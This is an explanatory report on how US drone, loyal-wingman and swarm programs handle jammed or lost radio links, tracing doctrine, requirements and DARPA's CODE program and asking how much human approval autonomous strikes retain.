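# Communications-denied operation as a design requirement in drone swarm and loyal wingman programs

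## What does an uncrewed aircraft need its radio link for?

Communications-denied operation is the ability of an uncrewed aircraft to continue its mission while it and its operator cannot exchange messages at all. The gap may last a few minutes or most of the flight. It can be caused by enemy jamming, a mountain blocking the signal, a failed part, or an order from the aircraft's own side to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Several US military programs now require this ability in new drones. The requirement poses a problem for armed aircraft because an operator cannot give them permission to fire while the link is down.

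The best-known armed drones, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are remotely piloted aircraft, so they need a radio link for a crew on the ground to fly them. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes how the US Air Force does this. A pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator share a control station in the United States. A separate crew near the runway launches the aircraft over a direct radio link and, after the climb, hands it over to the crew in the United States by satellite. A 1990s operating concept for the Predator, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, put the range of the direct link at about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometers). More recently, Reaper pilots have begun to take off and land by satellite too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite in ACE*, so more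 of the flight now depends on the satellite link.

A surveillance aircraft sends data over its satellite link faster than it receives flight commands. Intelsat, a satellite operator, gives 1 to 20 megabits per second as the usual range for the link down from the aircraft, with at least 10 ideal for high-definition video.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose a Reaper crew has to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that turns up too late for the day's plan into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Splitting these into eight makes it easier to see what the radio link carries.

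The remote crew first needs the link to navigate. An air operations center, the headquarters that directs air missions in a region, decides where the aircraft goes, and the pilot steers it there by sending commands over the link. The aircraft sends back video from a nose camera and data such as its location, its direction and the wind speed, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*.

The sensor operator then searches with the main camera, following priorities and search areas that commanders set beforehand. The link carries pointing commands up to the aircraft and continuous video down. Detection also happens on the ground, where the sensor operator or an image analyst watching the same feed from another site may notice a shape under a tree line, so the aircraft doesn't need onboard software that can recognize a launcher.

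People need the best picture they can get to identify an object. Air Force doctrine defines three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent. Clausen reports that analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun in zoomed-in images. Such fine distinctions depend on how much detail the link transmits.

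Staff at the air operations center do most of the work of choosing the launcher as a target. They check it against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, and match a weapon to it. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest stage. Meanwhile the crew has to keep the launcher in view, because a break in tracking may force them to identify it or even find it again. Losing the link for two minutes during this stage can therefore delay the strike by much longer.

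A commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the authority, authorizes weapon release. Doctrine favors delegating to whichever command post has the best information and direct communications with the weapon's operator. It also allows commanders to delegate to the aircrew, with criteria to meet before release. The order must be "sent to, received by, and understood by the operator". On a Reaper mission the operator is in a ground station, so the approval does not have to cross the aircraft's own link.

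The crew conducts an attack over the radio link. They confirm that the target is hostile, then send the aircraft the command to release the weapon. With a laser-guided missile, the sensor operator also has to keep the laser on the target until impact, which requires the link to work in both directions. Afterwards, the crew and analysts assess the damage from more video and may recommend a second strike.

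An armed drone can shorten this process because the aircraft that detects the target also carries the weapon. Finding and fixing the target may happen almost at once, and the crew may not need lengthy coordination before firing. But people at the other end of a radio link still make every judgment about the attack.

Because adversaries are expected to deny or degrade communications, the same doctrine calls for training people to act on the commander's intent when they lose contact with higher headquarters. That works for a fighter pilot, but a Reaper that loses its link to its pilot has nobody on board to act on that intent.

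### How a link fails by degrees

A radio link often degrades before it fails, which affects some steps of a strike more than others. Over a link that carries 10 kilobits (10,000 bits) per second, a 100-kilobyte image (800,000 bits) takes 80 seconds to arrive. A 100-byte message, long enough to name a target and approve an attack on it, takes less than a tenth of a second. These figures are illustrative, and real links add delays and error correction.

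| Message | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second | Time at 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short approval | 100 bytes | 0.00008 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Still image | 100 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds |
| One second of high-definition video | 1,250 kilobytes | 1 second | about 17 minutes |

On a bad link, the operator can still approve an attack but loses most of what they would want to look at first. Engineers can partly compensate by putting automatic target recognition on the aircraft. This software classifies objects in the sensor data, so the aircraft can send a line of text giving the type of target, such as a launcher, its position and the software's confidence, with perhaps one small picture. The operator still approves the attack, but largely on the basis of the software's description of the target.

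The US military groups bad links under the acronym DDIL. Chappell's *Keeping Defense Operations Connected* expands it as denied, degraded, intermittent and low-bandwidth, though others read the L as "limited". *C2 That Keeps Fighting When the Network Goes Dark*, a page by the vendor REDCOM, defines each term. On a denied link the signal is gone. A degraded link still works, but carries less, with longer delays or more errors. An intermittent link drops out unpredictably, as when an aircraft passes behind terrain. A limited link has so little capacity that somebody must decide which messages go through. The categories overlap in practice. A link running at 10 kilobits per second is limited if the radio never offered more, and degraded if a jammer has reduced it to that rate.

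Limited, degraded, intermittent and denied links call for different remedies. Smaller messages help on a limited or degraded link. On an intermittent link, the aircraft can store its reports and send them when contact returns, but an approval that arrives ten minutes late may refer to a scene that has changed. Only a denied link leaves the aircraft with no person to consult, and compressing messages does not solve that problem.

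A link can also fail in only one direction. Pilot training material such as CFI Notebook's *Lost Link* counts the failure of either direction as a lost link. This is sensible, because a crew that still receives video but cannot send commands can only watch the aircraft.

### What the aircraft does by itself

An uncrewed aircraft can lose its radio link without enemy action. Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* describes a Predator whose crew lost control of it about 16 hours into a mission. The crew could not restore the link, investigators could not determine why, and the aircraft's location was still unknown at the time of their report. In Kuwait in 2020, a Reaper lost its uplink while rolling down the runway after landing, because another American crew was trying to launch a different Reaper on the same frequency. The aircraft's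 built-in lost-link procedures took over, but it turned left off the runway and suffered what Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) calls catastrophic damage.

Lost-link behavior is what an aircraft's software makes it do when contact ends, so how much the aircraft can do depends on which software is aboard. At a 2026 symposium, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who heads the Air Force's buying of fighters and advanced aircraft, distinguished between flight autonomy and mission autonomy (Cantwell 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*). Flight autonomy is the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, while mission autonomy directs it as a weapon system, executing tactics and tasks. The Air Force buys the two separately so that it can change the tactics without touching the flight controls. *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach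 to robot-wingman autonomy* (Defense One 2026) reports that the Air Force has put mission software from RTX Collins on a General Atomics aircraft and software from Shield AI on an Anduril aircraft, using a common government-owned architecture. An aircraft with flight autonomy alone can survive losing contact with its operator, but it needs some mission autonomy to do anything useful in the meantime.

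The most cautious behavior when the link is lost is to fly a stored route home or to a recovery point. The aircraft can also loiter, circling at a set place in case contact returns. Procedures often combine the two. Under written instructions for the Shadow, a small US reconnaissance drone, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the aircraft goes to a designated holding point until the crew restores communications. If the crew can't restore them, it goes on to a landing point. Both behaviors suit peacetime, but in a war they would let the enemy cancel a mission by jamming the link for hours.

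A bolder choice is to let the aircraft continue against targets that an authorized person chose and approved before contact ended. The software then has to navigate, find the target, check that it is the right one, and attack. "Fire and forget" missiles are a precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them as using autonomous functions against targets that people have identified. How much the software has to judge varies greatly with the target. A bridge stays at its coordinates, but a launcher that an operator picked out an hour ago may have driven off, and the software may have to judge whether the vehicle now in view is the same one.

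Alternatively, the aircraft can search for targets that no person had chosen when the link failed. If it only records them, or holds its fire until contact returns, a person still decides whether to attack. If it may attack them, the software also chooses the targets, and a person has only given general permission in advance to strike whatever fits a description. US policy separates these cases by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select targets itself once activated.

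All four behaviors assume that the aircraft can work out where it is, which depends on a different radio signal. Satellite navigation such as GPS is broadcast, so the aircraft can receive it without an operator. *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016) quotes the head of US Strategic Command warning in 2015 that several countries had jammers for satellite communications and for GPS. An enemy may jam only one of them. A drone that loses only GPS can still send video, and its crew may guide it by landmarks, while one that loses only its operator can follow its stored route exactly. If it loses both, even returning to base becomes hard, because the aircraft must estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose errors grow with time, or by matching what its cameras see to a map. Claims that a drone works without communications and that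 it works without GPS therefore need separate evidence.

### Loyal wingmen and swarms

One of the two kinds of aircraft that dominate current programs is the collaborative combat aircraft, or loyal wingman, an uncrewed combat jet meant to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance among its possible missions, and puts its price at perhaps a third of a crewed fighter's. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional fleet of 1,000, two for each of some 500 advanced fighters. Moving the operator from a distant ground station to a nearby cockpit shortens the link, but the operator is then busy flying a fighter, so the orders are broad. In a test covered by The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls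 MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), an F-22 pilot told a drone to maneuver, change waypoints, fly a patrol and carry out simulated engagements. By October an F-22 pilot was giving high-level directives in flight to Anduril's actual wingman, the FQ-44, according to Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Anduril's prototype has also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, and its General Atomics rival has launched one from an internal bay, according to Singsit (2026), *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Before the Anduril shot, testers checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, which is evidence of how it performs with a working link but not without one.

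A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinates its own work with little human attention. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) puts the minimum size at three aircraft and the maximum in the thousands. A swarm's need for radio depends heavily on how it is controlled. Drones on preprogrammed paths, as in aerial light shows, can fly without an operator's instructions but can respond to little. Under centralized control, a ground station or one lead drone directs the rest, and losing contact with it can stop the whole group. Under distributed control, the drones share information and divide the work among themselves, which is usually called collaborative autonomy when one person supervises them. Distributed control requires additional links between the drones, usually over much shorter distances than the link to the operator. A jammer may cut the group off from its operator but leave these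 shorter links intact. If it cuts them as well, each drone has to act on the last data it received from the others.

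## Why do US planners assume the link will fail?

The United States built most of its drone fleet during wars against opponents who could do little to its satellite links. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the number of deployed unmanned systems grew from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011. By then the Air Force was keeping about 57 drone patrols in the air around the clock, with crews up to 7,000 miles (11,000 kilometers) away. The board, which independently advises the Secretary of Defense, warned that most of this experience came from "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority" and told program managers to start considering physical attack, jamming and cyberattack.

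Even in Iraq and Afghanistan, the board found, forces at first lacked the bandwidth to handle all the data their drones collected. So early official arguments for putting more software on the aircraft were partly about saving staff and bandwidth. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* stated the aim as reducing "the manpower burden and reliance on full-time high-speed communications links".

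The expectation that communications will fail in war is much older than the Predator drone. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an airpower think tank, notes that Marine Corps doctrine, first issued in 1996, treats degraded communications as a normal condition of war. Communications were unusually reliable in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the military bought aircraft suited to those conditions.

### The turn toward China and Russia

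From about 2012, official documents increasingly refer to "near-peer" opponents or "pacing competitors", usually meaning China and Russia. The Defense Science Board wrote that drones with little autonomy "remain extremely vulnerable" because they depend on satellite and line-of-sight control links. It wanted aircraft to have onboard software that could notice an event, assess it and change the plan, partly so that they would respond sensibly when communications failed. It also complained that programs made too little use of software that already worked, such as automatic return to base after a lost link.

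In February 2014, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited proposals for a program called Distributed Battle Management (DARPA, 2014). It warned in the announcement that US forces "may face degradation or denial of critical communications capabilities". Craig Lawrence, the program manager, said that many existing planning algorithms "assume assured communications". DARPA wanted software that would help pilots and airborne battle managers run a fight without that assurance. It had about $10.1 million for the first phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA releases solicitation for DBM program to plan air battles* (2014).

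Defense Media Network's *Distributed Battle Management* describes a scenario from the solicitation. A Navy E-2D radar and command aircraft is working with two F-35 fighters and a drone with an infrared sensor. The enemy jams the E-2D's radar, the data links between the aircraft, and the drone's satellite control link. The drone's software keeps it circling within communications range but away from enemy fighters. The drone then detects two fighters approaching. Software on the E-2D uses the drone's data to locate and identify them, then lists possible responses with the risk and chance of success of each. A human battle manager assigns the attack to the two F-35s, whose pilots carry it out.

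In this scenario the drone has lost contact with its operator but can still reach the E-2D, since its detections have to get there. Military & Aerospace Electronics adds that orders to the fighters might also travel through the drone. DARPA was therefore asking for software that could cope with a badly damaged network. People would still make the engagement decision, while the drone only had to survive, keep searching and pass on what it found.

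Later descriptions of the program suggest a more complete loss of communications. BAE Systems, one of the contractors, announced the program's completion in *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020) and described its software as a tool for "communications denied environments". But C4ISRNET reported that the software ranked messages by importance to get the most information down "the narrowest pipe", which helps only if some connection remains.

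The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) listed six operational problems that autonomy could ease. One was "intermittent communications". Others included the need for rapid decisions, large volumes of data and dangerous missions.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042* says that superiority in the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that radios and radars use, "can no longer be guaranteed or assumed". The department blames both its opponents' investment in electronic warfare and its own services' neglect of it. The roadmap refers to a requirement that unmanned systems operate in "communication-denied environments" and warns that artificial intelligence running on distant cloud computers might not suit such environments. It calls for designers to harden radios against attack and to have aircraft process data on board,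 then select what the operator most needs to receive.

The same roadmap describes a future armed wingman that would handle most of the identifying, tracking and ranking of targets, so that the operator could concentrate on "the decision to engage". That division of labor works only while the operator has at least a low-bandwidth link to the aircraft.

More recently, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) named China as the opponent. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, they start from its ability to "disrupt, deny, and degrade" the data behind US air operations. They propose giving collaborative combat aircraft the best available threat data before they enter contested airspace, and stationing electronic warfare experts near the front to update them without using vulnerable data links. These are recommendations, not requirements of the aircraft program.

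### Doctrine for people who are cut off

Air Force doctrine has changed along with the expected opponent. For decades, the service ran air campaigns by "centralized control and decentralized execution", meaning that one headquarters directed the aircraft and crews worked out how to carry out its orders. The Mitchell Institute (2023) called this a glaring weakness in a contested environment, because crews who lose contact with headquarters have no one directing them. According to Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, the service has replaced this rule with centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. The senior commander keeps overall authority, but subordinate commanders take on more of the day-to-day direction and can continue if they lose contact with headquarters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control*,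 last updated in January 2025, uses this framework.

The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 1-1, Mission Command* describes a precedent from the Second World War. General George Kenney, who commanded air forces in the Southwest Pacific, faced long distances and poor communications. He set up air task forces with their own planning staffs, gave each one units, missions and an area, and let them operate independently.

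The terms in these documents mean different things. DDIL describes the state of a link. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-0, Operations* refers to "contested, degraded, or operationally limited environments", and an environment can be contested while every radio in it still works. Doctrine is also written for people, so for a drone to follow a commander's intent, somebody has to turn that intent into boundaries, priorities and permissions that software can use, and load them before the drone loses contact.

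### What an opponent would attack

A second Mitchell Institute paper (2026) calls the current system for controlling air operations "brittle" against long-range strikes, electronic attack and constant surveillance. In 2012, the Defense Science Board listed satellite links, local radio links and the commercial computer hardware in ground stations among the weak points. The Board also noted that an enemy might not need a weapon, since it could outbid the United States for commercial satellite capacity.

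Neither organization says how long each kind of loss would last. The estimates below are rough and follow from how the links work.

| Target | Who loses contact | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Everyone using the affected channel, possibly across a whole region | As long as the jamming continues; months or more if the satellite is destroyed and there is no spare |
| Relay aircraft | Aircraft within its radio range, up to a few hundred kilometers | Hours, until another relay arrives |
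| Ground station | Every aircraft controlled through it, however far away | Minutes if a backup takes over; weeks if someone has to rebuild it |
| Local radio link | Aircraft near the jammer | Minutes, until the aircraft moves away or someone destroys the jammer |

The number of aircraft affected by an attack depends on how many share the targeted equipment or signal. How long the disruption lasts depends mostly on whether the enemy has damaged equipment or only jammed a signal. Jamming ends when the jammer stops transmitting, and its transmissions reveal its position. An enemy can also interrupt communications without hitting anything. If long-range missiles force a relay aircraft to stay 300 kilometers farther back, the drones at the front may be out of its range for as long as the threat lasts.

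How an aircraft should be programmed to respond to a lost link depends on the cause. Circling until contact returns is sensible near a local jammer, but if a satellite has been lost, the aircraft may run out of fuel first.

### From a threat to a requirement

The maker of a combat aircraft is obliged to plan for a failed link only once that assumption is in the aircraft's own requirements and contract. None of the documents above creates that obligation. The Defense Science Board gives advice, and its reports state that they do not necessarily represent the department's official position. Roadmaps guide spending, doctrine guides commanders, and DARPA solicitations, including the one for its later CODE program, are requests for research.

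Under the joint requirements process that the Pentagon used until 2025, this typically took four steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the services want a new reconnaissance drone:

1. Intelligence analysts write a threat assessment. They judge that the enemy can jam satellite links along a coast for 30 minutes at a time.
2. Military staff write a capability document, which states what the force must be able to do anyway. The drone must continue its search while out of contact.
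3. The staff attach a performance parameter, which turns the need into a number. The drone must search for at least 30 minutes without its operator, and preferably for two hours. If they make this a "key" parameter, a failure to meet it can lead the Pentagon to reconsider the whole program.
4. Testers turn the number into a test condition. They cut the link without warning at different points in the flight and count how often the drone finishes its search.

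The meaning of a requirement can shift as it passes from the capability document to software and testing. "Continue the mission" is clear enough for a reconnaissance drone, but for an armed one it could mean attacking a preselected target, attacking any target of a certain type, or only continuing to search. Unless the capability document specifies which, programmers and testers may decide for themselves. Tests can also simplify the threat. Real jamming comes and goes, and may garble some messages while letting others through, but it is simpler for testers to switch a radio off. An aircraft that passes such a test has shown that it can handle a complete loss of the link, but not necessarily a link that keeps returning for a few seconds.

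Safety rules also make it difficult to test software designed to change an aircraft's plan when nobody is in contact with it. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that test ranges required unmanned aircraft to follow scripted paths. If an aircraft left its path, the range often aborted the test, and in many cases the safety system damaged or destroyed the aircraft. The board also wanted more research into how reduced or delayed messages affect the decisions that people and machines make together. In its later roadmap, the Department of Defense recommended testing operators' controls and displays in scenarios that include degraded communications.

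The general reasoning behind these requirements is public, but the detailed threat assessments and exact performance figures for combat aircraft are usually classified. Outsiders can often tell that a program expects to lose communications, but seldom for how long or over what area. A company's claim that its drone "operates in denied environments" is hard to judge without those numbers.

### Total silence or a bad connection?

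Most official wording suggests that planners expect partial or intermittent loss. In DARPA's 2014 scenario, the aircraft still had some way to exchange data, and the Defense Science Board wrote of intermittent communications in 2016. The Pentagon has also kept paying for better links, which would make little sense if it expected none to survive. Shortly before announcing Distributed Battle Management, DARPA asked industry for radios that are hard to jam and detect, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for C2E electronic warfare program for jam-resistant stealthy communications* (2014). DARPA (2015) then solicited ways to pass data between aircraft with incompatible radios. The 2017–2042 roadmap refers repeatedly to denied environments but still promised anti-jam communications by the mid-2020s. In its 2026 paper on the brittle control system, the Mitchell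 Institute recommends spreading the network across relays on tanker aircraft, cheap drones and mobile ground sensors.

It is therefore fair to object that a requirement that assumes a total loss of communications treats the worst case as the normal one. The requirement adds software and testing to every aircraft, and it makes the case for letting machines choose targets look stronger than the expected conditions justify. Some of the Defense Science Board's arguments from 2012 support this objection, although the board was not making it. The board rejected giving an aircraft one fixed "level of autonomy" for a whole mission, because the division of work between person and computer can change between phases. It also warned that a system tuned closely to one expected situation tends to be brittle in others.

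US planners assume the link will fail because nobody can know in advance when it will go bad. An aircraft that can operate without a link should usually also manage with a poor one, but an aircraft that depends on even a poor link may be lost if it drops. This argument is convincing for navigation, avoiding threats and returning home, because the aircraft cannot stop and wait for instructions during those tasks.

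The case for autonomy is weaker for the decision to engage, because an aircraft with an intermittent link can wait and ask when contact returns. If the target is likely to disappear or fire before then, commanders must either accept that they may lose it or give the aircraft permission in advance. How often they would face that choice depends on how long the gaps in contact last compared with how long targets stay in view, and the official estimates of those gaps are mostly classified.

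## What did DARPA's CODE program require, and what did it show?

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, was a DARPA research program that ran from 2014 to 2019. Its contractors wrote software that lets one person direct a group of drones and lets the group keep operating when that person can no longer reach it. DARPA wanted software that the services could load onto aircraft they already owned, rather than a new aircraft. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice to industry, included cruise missiles and decoys among those aircraft.

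In that notice DARPA complained that missiles could not adapt when the situation changed and that drones could adapt only through their human crews. Aircraft close to the enemy also worked alone and relied on distant systems for navigation, targeting and communications. DARPA proposed collaborative autonomy, in which aircraft with modest equipment would help one another and so rely less on distant systems.

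### What DARPA asked for

DARPA issued the solicitation, numbered DARPA-BAA-14-33, in April 2014, two months after the one for Distributed Battle Management. It covered four areas of research, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014):

- Single-aircraft autonomy: software to manage an aircraft's own equipment and flight path, both routinely and when something has gone wrong.
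- Commander's interface: controls and displays that let one person follow several aircraft at once and step in where needed.
- Team autonomy: a shared picture of the surroundings, from which the aircraft make plans that use each one's strengths.
- Open architecture: a common framework into which other companies could plug their software, and which would keep the commander informed and in control despite jamming, poor communications or bad weather.

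DARPA planned three phases.

| Phase | Planned work | Planned dates | Planned budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis, architecture and critical technologies | Late 2014 to early 2016 | $14.3 million |
| 2 | Detailed design and first flights | Early to mid-2017 | $15 million |
| 3 | Full missions in three series of flight tests | Mid-2017 to end of 2018 | $25 million |

DARPA planned to spend $54.3 million in total, but its actual spending may have differed. The dates also shifted. DARPA had already awarded the main Phase 2 contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon by June 2016, according to its announcement *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016). Six other organizations with Phase 1 contracts supported them: Daniel H. Wagner Associates, Scientific Systems Company, Smart Information Flow Technologies, Soar Technology, SRI International and Vencore Labs. Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 award was worth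 $7.4 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing*. The magazine puts total investment in the program up to then at $11.7 million, but that figure probably covers Lockheed Martin alone, since DARPA had budgeted more than that for Phase 1.

CODE's technical specifications required developers to assume no more than 50 kilobits per second of radio communication back to the human commander, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). That is about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997, and one two-hundredth of the ideal rate for high-definition video. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons.

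Scharre argues that this link is enough for a person to approve targets. An untrained person can pick out a military vehicle in a fuzzy image of 10 to 20 kilobytes, and the link could carry one such image every two to three seconds. But if six aircraft shared the link and each sent a 20-kilobyte image at once, the last would arrive after about 19 seconds, not counting delays or errors.

CODE had to work over a very limited link as well as with no link at all. DARPA's public descriptions give no figure for how long the aircraft had to continue in complete isolation or how often they had to succeed. The closest they come is a general demand that the software be resilient to "bandwidth limitations and communications disruptions". Many different designs could meet that demand.

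### How one person directs the group

In CODE, the aircraft themselves do the work that a pilot and sensor operator do for a Reaper. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes aircraft that continuously evaluate themselves and their surroundings, then recommend what the team should do. The commander can approve the recommendation, reject it or send the team to collect more data. DARPA wanted one person to be able to handle six or more aircraft this way.

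The commander can also initiate a task. In an example from DARPA, the commander circles some aircraft on a screen, names them Group 1, circles part of the map and tells Group 1 to search it. The software makes those aircraft a sub-team, divides the search among them and reassigns their previous tasks to the remaining aircraft. The interface displays the new plan and its possible effects on other objectives.

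Because the aircraft carry different equipment, they can also do things together that none could do alone. One with a long-range sensor can locate a target and guide a less capable aircraft toward it. An aircraft that has lost its navigation can get help from its neighbors. Several can look at the same object from different angles with different sensors, which should improve identification. Scharre points out that this could partly make up for the poor record of automatic target recognition.

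Phase 1 tested these ideas only in simulation. Afterwards, DARPA and the two main teams picked about 20 autonomous behaviors to develop for missions in which communications, navigation and other parts of the targeting process might be compromised. The announcement did not list the behaviors. J.C. Ledé, the program's first manager, later compared the approach to a sports playbook, saying the military can add new tactics fairly easily from one mission to the next.

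### Who approves an attack?

DARPA described the commander's role in two ways that are not obviously consistent. On its program page, *CODE*, DARPA says the aircraft would present recommendations for a supervisor to approve or disapprove. In the next sentence, the aircraft would "find targets and engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement", calling on nearby aircraft with minimal supervision. Rules of engagement are orders that people write in advance about when forces may use their weapons. They usually describe circumstances rather than particular targets, so a drone could follow them exactly and still attack a vehicle that no person had seen.

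The two statements would be compatible if the commander approved each attack while the link worked and the rules governed attacks when it failed. But DARPA published no such arrangement, and the other evidence is mixed.

Scharre describes a video of the commander's screen, released in May 2016, in which a person approves every attack. The commander draws a box on the map and orders a group of aircraft to search for and destroy all antiaircraft artillery inside it. The aircraft find suspected targets and suggest what each one is. The commander confirms the identifications, but this does not yet give permission to fire. The group then submits a plan to strike a target it has identified, with 90 percent confidence, as an SA-12 air defense missile system. The plan includes a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, which shows a hospital just outside the affected area. The commander approves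 the strike by clicking "Yes". This procedure needs a working link at least twice for each target, once to confirm the identification and once to approve the strike.

In another DARPA video, a person chooses an air defense missile site before launch and sends two teams of aircraft to attack it. On the way, an unexpected high-priority target appears. One team diverts to attack it while the other continues to the original site. According to the video, this happens under the commander's supervision, but Scharre takes this to mean that the aircraft don't need permission before attacking. On that reading, the aircraft would be semi-autonomous weapons when attacking the original site, which was preselected, and autonomous weapons when attacking the emergent target.

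A commander whose role is limited to intervening can stop a bad attack only while the link holds. Once it drops, the aircraft still have permission to attack, and the commander cannot withdraw that permission. Pentagon policy separately limits what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack after losing contact, but as Scharre describes these two videos, the link does not fail in either.

DARPA's instructions to developers also left the matter unsettled. They called for a "targeting chipset", most likely a set of small images cut from larger ones, so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DARPA took that phrase from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgment but does not prohibit such weapons.

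DARPA came closest to an explanation in 2016, when it wrote that the software either executes a new plan directly or waits for the commander's approval, "depending on pre-set mission rules". People therefore decide before takeoff whether a plan will need approval. DARPA was writing about plans in general, such as a new search pattern, and did not say whether the same setting could cover the release of a weapon. It also did not say whether aircraft that lose the link while a plan is awaiting approval drop the plan, hold it until contact returns, or carry it out. If they carried out a strike plan, they would be attacking without the commander's approval.

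Scharre put the question to Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE. Tousley said the final decision rests with humans, but whether a person must authorize each target would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be looser in an intense war against an equal opponent. He also doubted that communications would disappear entirely, because an enemy who could jam a 1,000-mile link would find it much harder to jam one between two missiles 300 meters apart. He still wanted a low-data-rate link to keep a person involved. At about the same time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to leave decisions about airstrikes to human controllers.

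CODE required software that could find, identify and attack targets with very little human help, but it did not require aircraft to choose their own targets. DARPA left it to commanders and policymakers to decide how much help a person must give. In Tousley's view, the agency's job was to show that the capability could exist.

### What flew at China Lake and Yuma

In the Phase 2 flights at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each led a team flying RQ-23 Tigersharks, small drones fitted with CODE hardware and software that could control their direction, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA reported in *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) that the flights validated the software architecture and the framework for testing it. It claimed only "promising progress" toward the more ambitious goal of collaborative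 autonomy. It then chose Raytheon alone to finish the software in Phase 3.

The flights most relevant to communications-denied operation took place later in 2018, over three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off communications and GPS for what DARPA called extended periods. The aircraft went on to navigate and to search for, locate and "engage" both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission, all behind a simulated air defense network.

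DARPA wrote that, with communications degraded or denied, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and pursued their objectives without live human direction. It did not define the phrase, but it contrasted CODE with older drones, which reverted to their last programmed mission when they lost contact. The phrase therefore probably means that the aircraft store the commander's objectives and limits and can change the plan for meeting them. If a new radar appears across the planned route, for example, an older drone keeps to its stored instructions, while a CODE group can fly around the radar or give the task to an aircraft in a better position.

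In February 2019 DARPA held a final demonstration at Yuma with six Tigersharks and as many as 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Over four runs, the test team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to see how the group coped. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation network that supplied these virtual elements.

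These flights are decent evidence that the software could keep a group of real aircraft working together without direction from the commander. The six real aircraft had to deal with wind, timing errors and imperfect radios, which a laboratory simulation can easily leave out. The flights are much weaker evidence about attacks, because the targets, the air defenses and most of the aircraft were simulated, and DARPA reported no weapon release. The software received virtual missile launchers as data, with whatever errors the simulation added, which tested how the group reacts to a detection but not whether its sensors would recognize a real launcher under camouflage netting.

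The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. If a group takes 20 seconds to agree on a new plan, an aircraft flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers about 550 meters, and one flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour covers about 5.5 kilometers. DARPA said it had scaled the simulated threats to match the slower drones, which is reasonable, but the software would still have to decide faster on a jet.

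DARPA also did not say which communications were offline, or whether the testers jammed the radios or switched them off. The aircraft were sharing information and dividing up tasks, so they must have been able to exchange at least some messages. Most likely the testers cut the link to the commander and left the short links between the aircraft working, at least part of the time.

DARPA's announcements do not make clear whether a person approved the attacks on "pop-up targets". Taken at face value, the phrase means that the software picked targets as they emerged and attacked them, in simulation, while no person was in contact. But the commander might have approved the new targets before the link went down or when it briefly came back, or might have authorized a whole class of targets in advance.

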